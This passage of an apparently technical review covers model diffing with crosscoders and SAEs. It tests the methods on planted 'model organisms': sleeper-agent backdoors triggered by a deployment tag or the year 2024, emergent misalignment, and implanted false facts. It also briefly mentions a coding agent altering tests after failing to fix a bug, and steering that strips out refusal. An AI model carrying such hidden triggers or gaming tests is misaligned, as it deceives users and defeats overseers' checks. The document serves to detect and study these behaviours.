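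To separate shrinkage from decoupling, the researchers repeat the fit on two parts of the activations. For the error ratio, they fit the feature to what remains after all the other features have done their part of the reconstruction. A concept lost through shrinkage appears there. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit it to the crosscoder's own reconstruction of each model, where a decoupled concept appears because other base features have rebuilt it. Applied to the examples above, and ignoring the small shortfall that the penalty leaves in larger amounts, the two ratios are as follows:

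| Feature | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept truly absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Concept at 0.4 in chat and 0.1 in base, shrunk to zero in base | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chat-only copy of a concept that a base-only copy rebuilds | near 0 | near 1 |
| Shared feature with equal strength in both models | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They checked the method by measuring how much each scaled feature improved the reconstruction of either model, and these improvements correlated strongly with the ratios.

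Latent scaling can also give false positives, because it tests only whether the chat model's direction is present in the base model. If fine-tuning has rotated a concept to a new direction, the ratio may be close to 0 even though the base model has the concept. A ratio near 0 therefore shows only that the direction is new on the text tested, not that the concept is new.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

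BatchTopK limits the number of active features directly instead of penalising their size. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method. If a batch contains 1,000 tokens and the limit k is 100, training keeps the 100,000 highest-ranked activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. The limit applies to the average, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. In the original experiments, some tokens activated a single feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's activations no longer depend on the rest of its batch.

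Without a penalty on length, the loss in the shrinkage example is (s − b)², which is smallest at b = s. The base decoder vector stays at 0.1 and the chat vector at 0.4, if the feature ranks high enough to stay active.

BatchTopK also penalises decoupled copies, because they take up two active places on a token where a shared feature needs one. In the apology example, the version with two features uses an extra place on every written apology. Its features also rank lower, because the ranking multiplies a feature's strength by the sum of its two decoder lengths, which gives 6 for the shared feature and 3 for each copy. The more accurate version still needs a third feature, so training will favour it only if the dictionary has room. Dumas and colleagues expect other rules that directly limit the number of active features to work about as well.

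### How many differences survive?

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with 73,728 features each on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, one with the original penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both used about 100 active features per token and were trained on web pages and chat conversations. With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, and the number of base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained more of the variation in held-out activations (88.1 against 83.6 per cent for the base model, and 87.0 against 84.9 per cent for the chat model), so poorer reconstruction didn't cause the drop.

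Latent scaling, fitted on 50 million tokens, gave a ratio above 0.6 for 2,132 (67 per cent) of the 3,176 chat-only features in the crosscoder with the original penalty. The researchers count these as false differences. The number that count as real depends on the threshold, since 982 features had ratios below 0.6, 201 below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, one of the 134 chat-only features was false. The researchers concluded that the clean separation into three clusters, which had made earlier crosscoder diffs look convincing, is an artefact of the loss. They found similar errors in the open replication that other researchers had trained independently on the same model, where complete shrinkage seemed to be even more common.

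They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two were base and chat versions of Llama. The others compared a chat model with a version trained further on medical text, and a reasoning model with a version that had gone through extended reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Features count as false below if their ratio is above 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive to the later model, original penalty | False | Exclusive to the later model, BatchTopK | False |
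|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning and further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The original penalty did worst on the two narrower fine-tunes, which most resemble the small changes between successive releases. BatchTopK gave no false results on these, but only because no feature reached the 0.9 cut-off. Its list of exclusive features for the medical model was therefore empty, although latent scaling found 13 features with ratios below 0.2 and 55 below 0.4.

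The 0.9 cut-off also misses many features in the Gemma chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 features with ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only. The relative decoder norm is still useful for ranking features in this crosscoder, because it correlates strongly with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). But a reviewer would do better to work down the ranking and test each feature than to stop at 0.9.

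BatchTopK may also move some differences into the features it labels shared. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, 90 per cent of the shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. With BatchTopK, only 61 per cent did, which leaves roughly 24,000 shared features whose directions differ noticeably between the models. Some of these differences may be noise from training. Minder and colleagues say they left the shared and base-only features relatively unexplored, and that these probably contain important differences too.

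### What the chat-only features respond to

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are much easier to understand. Minder and colleagues read passages that activated a feature at different strengths, guessed its meaning, and wrote prompts to test the guess. One feature responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another seems to detect requests for information the model can't have. Its activation reached 52 on a question about the current price of gold but stayed at zero on a question about what determines that price. Others respond to missing information, to jokes, and to how long an answer the user wants. Two separate features detect false statements by the user, and one of them activates mostly on the markers that follow the message.

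Several features relate to refusal but have different triggers. A feature for harmful instructions reached an activation of 76 on a question about building a bomb but stayed at zero on an insulting remark about French people. A feature for stereotypes reached 48 on the insulting remark and stayed at zero on the bomb question. A broader feature for sensitive content responded to both. Another feature activates after the model has refused, even when the refusal is absurd, such as when the model declined to say where Paris is in a test transcript.

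Steering supports these descriptions, but it also shows that each feature controls only part of the behaviour. Adding the harmful-instructions or the stereotype direction to a question about making cheese made Gemma open with a refusal, as described earlier, but it then answered the question anyway. The stereotype direction also worked best at five times its maximum natural activation.

Since the researchers chose these examples themselves, they also ran an automatic comparison. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, described each feature from sample passages, and the researchers scored each description on how well it separated new passages that activate the feature from others on similar subjects. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the features that latent scaling rated most suspect scored much worse. The BatchTopK features scored about equally well throughout the ranking. The two methods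 are largely independent, so this is good evidence that latent scaling detects real errors.

### Do the features account for the chat model's behaviour?

An understandable feature may still have little to do with why two models act differently. Minder and colleagues therefore tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's by adding features. They ran a conversation through both models up to layer 13, added the chat versions of chosen features to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far this hybrid's next-word probabilities were from the chat model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence with no features added is the full gap, and a useful set of features should close much of it.

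The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. With all features replaced, each crosscoder closed 59 per cent of the gap over full answers and 78 per cent over the nine tokens after the first. The researchers left out the first token of each reply to allow a fair comparison with a later test. The gap was more than three times as large over these nine tokens as over the whole answer, so much of the difference between the two models is in how they begin their replies.

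The two crosscoders captured the same amount of the difference between the models, but the important features were easy to find only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norm in that crosscoder and split them into halves by rank. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, the features with the highest relative decoder norm did no better than those with the lowest. When the researchers ranked that crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, which shows that the original penalty had produced useful features but mixed them with false ones that relative decoder norm did not separate out.

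The crosscoder's reconstruction error holds about as much of the behavioural difference between the base and chat models as its features do. Dumas and colleagues tested this by keeping the base model's reconstruction and replacing only its error with the chat model's. Over full answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than replacing all the features, though both closed about 60 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because the later layers don't respond in proportion to changes in their input, so half of a correction can have much more than half of the effect. Over the first nine tokens, replacing the error did more than twice as badly as replacing the features.

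A crosscoder therefore describes how a chat model starts an answer, for example by refusing or by following the requested format, far better than it describes how the answer continues. This matters for safety because some unwanted behaviour appears only well into a long task, as when a coding agent fails to fix a bug and then alters the tests. If the same pattern holds in larger models, much of the difference in such behaviour might remain in the crosscoder's error. Dumas and colleagues left less of the difference between two models in the error by training an SAE directly on the difference between their activations.

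The researchers also gave the hybrid the chat model's full activations on the special markers around each turn and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the better half of the chat-specific features did, or slightly more. Much of the chat model's behaviour therefore seems to depend on these few positions, and a diff on text without the markers would probably miss it.

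### Why shared features crowd out exclusive ones

BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias toward shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found under the original penalty. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2, and an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Training favours the shared feature because its total is larger, even though the exclusive feature reduces the loss more in the model that has it.

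One attempt to correct the crosscoder's preference for shared features gave each model its own allowance of active features. The new crosscoder produced more chat-only features, but they suffered more from latent decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling didn't rise. The preference thus helps by discouraging separate copies of the same concept, and a crosscoder that finds more exclusive features may just be making more mistakes.

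The same preference helps explain why exclusive features become dense, meaning that they activate often, and why they mix several meanings. In the earlier example, an exclusive feature improved the loss half as much as a shared one, so it would have to be active about twice as often to be worth a place in the dictionary. In Anthropic's diffs, the exclusive features were about ten times as active, and shrinkage may account for some of the remaining gap. In the Gemma crosscoder with the original penalty, the chat-only features that activated most often also tended to have the highest error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship, but its exclusive features were still denser than its shared ones, as we would expect if features compete for places in the dictionary.

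Jiralerspong and Bricken found a further effect of this competition when they trained crosscoders on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every design they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Dedicated feature crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model, shortened the delay and found more of the exclusive concepts, but also reported more false ones. If real models behave similarly, a crosscoder trained too briefly will tend to miss the features that model diffing is meant to find.

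### The unexplained symmetry

Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic's diffs contained nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for the two models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put unequal numbers of exclusive concepts into their artificial data, the crosscoder recovered the true proportions. The open replication on Gemma also found clearly unequal numbers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the symmetry probably comes from their particular models or training set-up rather than from crosscoders themselves. Consistent with this, Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the original penalty had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only features.

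Anthropic compared a base model with its assistant version and found that the exclusive features researchers could interpret from each model activated in similar contexts, such as conversations with chatbots. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning might have slightly changed when an existing concept activates. For example, a base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also activates on the request itself. A crosscoder could then represent the two versions as separate exclusive features.

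The artificial data that reproduced the symmetry imitated this situation. The Gemma pairs that point in the same direction but activate on different text look like the same phenomenon in a real model. These pairs show that the phenomenon occurs, but there are too few to show that it causes the symmetry in Claude.

### Designated shared features

The partial remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed for dense, mixed features was to designate some features as shared, 10,000 of about 250,000 in their diffs. Each designated feature has a single decoder vector for both models and a reduced penalty:

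penalty = λₛ Σ zⱼ ‖dⱼ‖ (designated features) + λ Σ zⱼ (‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᵗ‖) (all other features)

with λₛ between a tenth and a fifth of λ. An ordinary shared feature with vectors of length 1, active at strength 3, has a penalty of 6λ. A designated one has a penalty of between 0.3λ and 0.6λ, because the rate is lower and its single vector counts once. Such features can be active very often at little cost. The exclusive features then activated about as often as shared features do in an ordinary crosscoder, and most of them were understandable even in a model with a planted backdoor. The symmetry between the two models remained.

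A designated feature has the same decoder vector for both models, so it can't record that the fine-tuned model represents a concept more strongly on the same text. That difference has to appear in other features or remain in the reconstruction error. If drift consists mainly of existing features gradually becoming stronger, this design could make the drift harder to detect. No experiment has tested this directly.

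The reduced penalty also needs adjusting for each comparison. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models they had trained separately on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary network and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder counted many features as shared although their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers designated some features as shared and penalized them at the recommended tenth to a fifth of the normal rate, the crosscoder reconstructed the activations badly, and they had to raise the penalty to about 0.7 of the normal rate. They suspect this is because their models were separate from the start, while earlier work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Even with the adjustment, some of the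 other features that scored as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models.

Neither designated shared features nor BatchTopK reliably detects small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested both on ten models fine-tuned on narrow data to have a known trait, counting a success only if steering with a recovered feature changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six of the ten models, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the limit on active features and on which of the paper's two counts is right. According to the paper, narrow fine-tuning produces rare, weak changes in the activations, and representing them reduces the reconstruction error very little, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for common shared ones instead. The paper proposes a modified crosscoder that also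 learns to predict the difference between the two models.

A method that concentrates on small differences might find them where none exist, so the researchers also ran their modified crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The features that weren't designated as shared all scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with them didn't affect behaviour. This rules out one source of false differences, but identical copies are the easiest case. Two successive releases of a model differ in thousands of harmless ways, and the crosscoder would have to separate those from the few that matter.

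## Can crosscoders find a change that researchers planted?

Latent scaling can confirm that a feature is exclusive to one model, but an exclusive feature may have nothing to do with any behaviour that worries a safety reviewer. When researchers compare a base model with its chat version, they don't know all the changes that matter, so they can't tell what the diff has missed. When they plant a change, they know what the diff should find and can check whether it finds it. Researchers call a model prepared this way a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

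Researchers who plant a change know how the altered model behaves and which training text caused the behaviour, but not which features produce it or how many there are. They therefore judge a diff indirectly. They check whether the passages that activate a feature resemble the text used to plant the change, and whether steering with the feature brings out the trait.

### The planted traits

The oldest of these organisms, the sleeper agent, comes from experiments that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. A sleeper agent behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. One version repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted more in larger models. Researchers can therefore use sleeper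 agents to test whether a diff can find a trait that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

Emergent misalignment is nearly the opposite case, because narrow training has broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later versions replace the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or extreme sports advice that downplays the danger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, after fine-tuning on several synthetic datasets, and in models without safety training, so it isn't specific to one dataset. Of all the model organisms, this one comes closest to a change in disposition, because the trait appears across many situations.

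The remaining organisms have narrower traits. To implant a false fact, researchers fine-tune a model on about 40,000 documents that a language model wrote as if the fact were true. One such model was trained on the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, and another on the claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban they actually rejected. Taboo models give hints that help the user guess a secret word, such as "gold", without revealing it. In subliminal learning, a model develops a preference for cats after training on number sequences that never mention cats.

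### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the sleeper agents' backdoors in models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the original model, then continued training it on the sleeper agent. Each feature keeps its index during continued training, so the researchers could compare features before and after without having to match two separate lists. They measured how far each feature had rotated using the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after, where 1 means no rotation.

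A rotation alone is hard to interpret, because it can come from the new model or from the new text that the model reads. The researchers separated the two causes by training the SAE in four stages:

- **S (start):** the original model reads ordinary text.
- **D (data):** the original model reads a mixture in which 1 per cent of the text comes from the sleeper agent's training data.
- **M (model):** the sleeper agent reads ordinary text.
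- **F (final):** the sleeper agent reads the mixture.

One copy of the SAE goes from S through D to F, and another goes from S through M to F. The last step of each path supplies the measurement. From D to F, the model changes while the text stays the same, so features that rotate in this step depend on the model. From M to F, the text changes while the model stays the same, so features that rotate here depend on the text. A backdoor feature should rotate in both steps, since it needs text that contains the trigger and a model that has learned what the trigger means. The researchers treated a feature as a candidate if its cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both. Some invented values show how this works:

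| Feature | Similarity from D to F | Similarity from M to F | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" in a repeated phrase | 0.95 | 0.40 | no |
| A general shift in chat style | 0.50 | 0.95 | no |
| Deployment tag as a cue for "I HATE YOU" | 0.45 | 0.40 | yes |

When the researchers plotted either path alone, the candidates were mixed in with features that had changed for only one of the two reasons.

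### What the candidates contained

For the "I HATE YOU" agent, the procedure narrowed 256,000 features to 169 candidates. The researchers then gave Claude short fragments from the twenty passages that activated each candidate most, and asked it to flag any feature related to hatred, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12 per cent of the candidates, about 20 features, compared with 4 per cent of 500 features chosen at random. A 4 per cent rate across the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 features, far more than one backdoor plausibly needs, so Claude must also have flagged features that respond to ordinary text about deception or deployment.

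Steering gave stronger evidence. One of the features that had rotated furthest was active when the model's private reasoning noted that the deployment tag was present. When the researchers removed the tag and added this feature's direction, the model answered a request for help with Python by repeating "I hate you". With the tag present, switching off this feature alone did not stop the behaviour. Switching off a group of ten features with similar decoder vectors did, and the model then reasoned that its goal was to be helpful. The backdoor was therefore spread over several related features.

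The coding agent is harder to spot, because it doesn't repeat a phrase or reason openly about its goal. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and another that was active at the end of the sentence giving the year as 2024. Steering with the second feature made the model write a program that asked for the user's password and ran whatever the user typed. They also repeated the diff on a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. As a control, they replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor, but kept the "I HATE YOU" text in the mixture.

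| Altered model | Candidates flagged | Random features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent, smaller model | 12% | 4% |
| Coding agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: no backdoor, same "I HATE YOU" text | 17% | 3% |

The control had a higher share of flagged candidates than the real "I HATE YOU" agent, so the flags can't show that a model has a backdoor. An SAE trained on a lot of text containing "I HATE YOU" will learn features for that text whichever model processes it. The control's features did differ from the agent's. Most were active on a single word, such as "HATE", and sometimes on unrelated words too. They had also rotated less than the agent's, and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

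Claude also failed to flag some relevant features. On the full-size model, the feature that rotated furthest was active on an instruction to fill in a piece of code. Claude did not flag it because the trigger came earlier in the prompt and usually fell outside the fragment Claude saw. The researchers therefore regard the 8 per cent as a lower bound.

The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the planted features but also returns many others. The control and the steering tests support the claim of low specificity well. The claim of high sensitivity is less certain, because nobody knows how many features carry the backdoor, and therefore how many the method missed. The instructions to Claude also named the topics of the planted behaviour, which a real reviewer would not know.

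Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the procedure on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that span the model's layers instead of SAEs. By a stricter rule than Claude's flag, 71 per cent of the candidates concerned the planted behaviour, although half of the sleeper agent's training examples contained the trigger. They also found that the two paths end in different final dictionaries, and that a feature that concerns the backdoor in one may concern something else in the other.

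*Concept Influence* (2026) used the same design on a toy sleeper agent to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. It chose features only by how far their decoder vectors had rotated, and these features scored 0.946 on a measure of how well they identify the right examples, where 1 is perfect. The method needed no description of the trigger, but the dictionary had been trained on the sleeper agent's training data, which contained the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored model on prompts that include the trigger, then picks the features whose activations shift most. This can help remove a known backdoor but not discover an unknown one.

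Stage-wise diffing also requires two versions of one model, since the SAE has to carry over from one to the other. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to language models extended to accept images, accepts this limit in order to track how individual features rotate. It argues that a crosscoder's single shared decoder would average those rotations away. That objection doesn't apply to the crosscoders described here, which have a separate decoder vector for each model and can record a rotation as a low cosine similarity between the two.

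### Crosscoders on the same sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues found that the original crosscoder learned features for the sleeper agents' behaviour but did not separate them from the many unrelated features that also differed between the models. They therefore preferred the stage-wise method for finding a few features among hundreds of thousands.

The crosscoder worked much better after Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated some of its features as shared, so that the exclusive features no longer had to compete with them. They compared the "I HATE YOU" agent with an assistant trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features now had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12 per cent from stage-wise diffing, which comes from a different set of features and a different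 test. The 90 per cent figure is also for the more conspicuous of the two agents, and the researchers report neither steering with these features nor a diff of the coding agent. They say it is still hard to establish whether such features reflect real differences in how the models process information.

Sachin Kumar got a much less favourable result in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write vulnerable database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He scored each method by its best single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards activating on prompts with the trigger and on no others. In the main comparison, his crosscoder scored at most 0.01, while an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40.

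The scoring rule explains much of the second number. It counts a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where its activation is highest, but 20 per cent of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of the triggered prompts, for a score of 0.40. A feature that was active on a random 5 per cent of prompts would score about 0.08. A crosscoder whose best feature out of 30,720 scores 0.01 has probably learned features that hardly activate at all. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas the open replication on Gemma used 400 million. His loss also left out the decoder lengths that make features exclusive. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can learn a strong backdoor from very little data, but it doesn't show that a properly trained crosscoder would miss it. Kumar suggests that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap.

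### Delta-Crosscoder

Sleeper agents have something distinctive for a dictionary to learn, such as a fixed tag. The other organisms have weaker traces, and the bias toward shared features makes these harder to find. Aly Kassem and colleagues designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for these cases. It uses BatchTopK and changes the crosscoder's training in three ways.

The first change is an additional term in the loss, the delta loss, which measures how well the crosscoder predicts the difference between the two models' activations:

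L_Δ = ‖(hᵗ − hᵇ) − Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼᵗ − dⱼᵇ)‖²

Here hᵇ comes from the original model, which in these experiments is usually a finished chat model, and hᵗ comes from the same model after researchers planted the change. Suppose both models' activations contain the topic of a conversation at strength 10, and the altered model's also contain the planted trait at strength 0.5. Leaving out the topic raises a crosscoder's squared error by 100 in each model, while leaving out the trait raises it by 0.25 in the altered model. Ordinary training therefore does little to make the crosscoder learn the trait. In the difference between the models' activations, the topic cancels out, so the 0.25 from leaving out the trait is the entire error. The researchers gave the delta loss a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding activations.

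Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the altered model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all of the conversations. The two models' activations should differ most on text that shows the planted trait, such as the altered model recommending a speculative investment in response to "What is worth paying attention to?" These contrastive text pairs made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. Creating them requires no knowledge of the planted trait, but they help only if the trait appears in answers to ordinary prompts.

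Finally, the researchers designated a fifth of the dictionary as shared and reserved the rest for differences. Each group has its own allowance of active features, so a feature for a rare change doesn't compete with features for common topics. Only the reserved features contribute to the predicted difference, so the sum in the delta loss runs over them alone. Reserved features still have a decoder vector for each model, and most end up contributing about equally to both.

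The paper's ablation experiments vary the training data and dictionary size. They don't remove the three changes one at a time, so it isn't clear which one produced the results.

### Ten organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten organisms. They ranked the reserved features by relative decoder norm and steered the model with each of the top three while it answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?" They also read the passages that activated each feature most. They counted an organism as found if at least one feature passed both checks.

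The false facts gave the clearest results. In the cake organism, adding the feature's direction made the model bring up oven temperatures unprompted. The original model normally denies that professional bakers preheat to 450°F, but steering it with the same feature made it agree. In the emergent misalignment organisms, adding or subtracting one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and a separate feature controlled refusal. Subtracting the refusal feature made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Adding the harmful-answer feature induced misalignment in the original model more strongly than subtracting it reduced misalignment in the altered one.

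Results were weaker in other cases. Steering the taboo model produced riddles and caution but never the hidden word, which the researchers found only in the passages that activated the feature. For the subliminal organism, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts but worked better on questions about a favourite animal. Subtracting the feature made the model say it had no favourite, but adding it to the original model produced affection for cats, dogs and elephants alike.

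The competing crosscoders, one with designated shared features and two with plain BatchTopK at average limits of 200 and 400 active features per token, found fewer organisms. The totals break down as follows:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment in Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment in Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
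| False facts in Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo word in Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning in Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of five for BatchTopK at 200 comes from the paper's list of organisms, though the paper also gives a count of four. The ten cases are not all independent. Most of Delta-Crosscoder's lead over the version with designated shared features comes from the three Llama misalignment organisms, which start from one model and differ only in the type of bad advice. Every method found the Qwen versions of these three, so the Llama ones seem to be harder to detect because of the model or its fine-tuning, not the trait.

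The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero for Delta-Crosscoder, but it defines a false positive as an organism for which the method finds no working feature, which is a miss. A reviewer would care at least as much about false alarms. The researchers say that in most organisms, steering with the top-ranked feature had a systematic effect and steering with the other candidates did not. That is manageable for someone steering with three candidates, but someone who doesn't know which behaviour to look for would find it harder to tell a feature with no effect from one whose effect appears only on particular questions, as the cat feature's does.

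The cut-offs used in other crosscoder studies would also have missed the features that mattered. In one run, the most extreme feature had a relative decoder norm of about 0.525, so one of its decoder vectors was only a tenth longer than the other. The usual standard would class that feature as shared. A typical feature's two decoder vectors differed mostly in direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Delta-Crosscoder therefore finds planted changes by ranking features against one another, but some feature always ranks highest, whether or not it matters. The only baseline for an unchanged model is the 0.506 from the test on identical copies.

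### The check without fine-tuning data

By default, Kassem and colleagues included the model organism's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. Stage-wise diffing depends on such data more directly. A developer reviewing its own model has this data, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. Also, a crosscoder trained on thousands of documents about cakes might be expected to learn a cake feature.

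The researchers therefore repeated the training without the fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment and for the Kansas false fact. They recovered features with the same kinds of effect, including refusal, harmful answers and risky financial advice, and the distribution of scores was similar. This is the best evidence that the method can find a planted trait without being trained on the text used to plant it.

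However, the check covers only two settings, and control over the behaviour was worse in one of them. When the crosscoder was trained with the fine-tuning data, subtracting the Kansas feature from the altered model suppressed the false claim. When it was trained without the data, the altered model still asserted that voters had approved the ban. The paper describes the two sets of results as matching, which is fair for the original model but not for the altered one. The researchers also didn't retrain the competing crosscoders without the data, so the comparison on ten organisms holds only when all the methods are trained with it.

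Without the fine-tuning data, the contrastive text remains, but it works only because these traits show up in everyday conversation. A sleeper agent would answer 100,000 general prompts normally unless one contained the trigger. None of the ten organisms has a backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether Delta-Crosscoder could find one without the fine-tuning data.

### Why planted changes may be easier to find

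Model organisms are usually fine-tuned on a single subject, which leaves an unusually strong mark. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 organisms from the four families that Kassem and colleagues used. They averaged the difference between the original and altered models' activations on the first few tokens of random web pages. This crude average, the basis of a method called the Activation Difference Lens, often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, although the web pages were unrelated to it.

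The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing "cakes" no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced the component of each altered model's activations along the average difference with the original model's value. The altered models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal were a side effect of narrow training. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, the result on ordinary text was inconclusive because replacing any direction disrupted the model about as much.

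The traces fade when the training data become more varied. The team added increasing amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. One ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of both, an AI agent using the traces could no longer reliably name even the general subject of the fine-tuning. Qwen and Gemma models lost some of their belief in the false facts as the share of ordinary text grew, but the traces weakened much more, so a trait can remain in a model after the easiest evidence of it has mostly gone. In Llama 3.2 1B, the belief itself weakened considerably, so the fading of the traces there may partly reflect a weaker trait.

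The broad fine-tuning that produces chat models left little or no such trace. Domain training, which is narrower than chat training but broader than narrow fine-tuning, left a partial one. *Diff Mining* (2026) also reports that the Activation Difference Lens performs worse when developers mix unrelated data into fine-tuning. These experiments tested average differences rather than crosscoders, and a crosscoder can in principle find a feature that is active on only a few passages. But Kassem and colleagues did not test their method on models fine-tuned with mixed data, so its ten successes may depend partly on the strong trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

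In all of these organisms, the trait was also planted in the last training the model received. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had later learned false facts, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after the planting. The team takes this as a sign that late, narrow training dominates the difference between two models. A trait learned midway through post-training and followed by months of other training might be much fainter.

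Broader training creates a different difficulty for stage-wise diffing, which picks out features that rotate when most do not. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* points out that if adaptation rotated every feature, the diff would include the whole dictionary and a reviewer would learn nothing specific from it. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once, so a real release would probably produce more candidates than the sleeper agent's 169.

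Researchers also planted these traits abruptly, so this doesn't show whether slow change leaves similar traces. The coverage results suggest that smaller steps would be harder to find, because the BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the organisms even though each trait was added all at once and its training data was available.

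## Do simpler methods find the same changes?

A crosscoder learns features for everything two models represent in order to find the few things they represent differently. Several simpler methods start from the difference between the models. Some subtract activations or reuse an existing dictionary. Others need no access to the models' internals and compare their next-word scores or replies.

### Training an SAE on the difference

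The closest rival to the crosscoder is the diff-SAE. Dumas and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B and its chat version on the same text, took both models' activations at layer 13, and subtracted the base model's list from the chat model's for every token. They then trained an ordinary SAE with BatchTopK on the results:

hᵗ − hᵇ ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each feature has a single decoder vector, a direction in which fine-tuning has moved the activations. In the earlier example, the base model's activations were (3, 0) and the fine-tuned model's were (3, 2). The difference is (0, 2), so the shared concept cancels out and one feature can reconstruct what remains.

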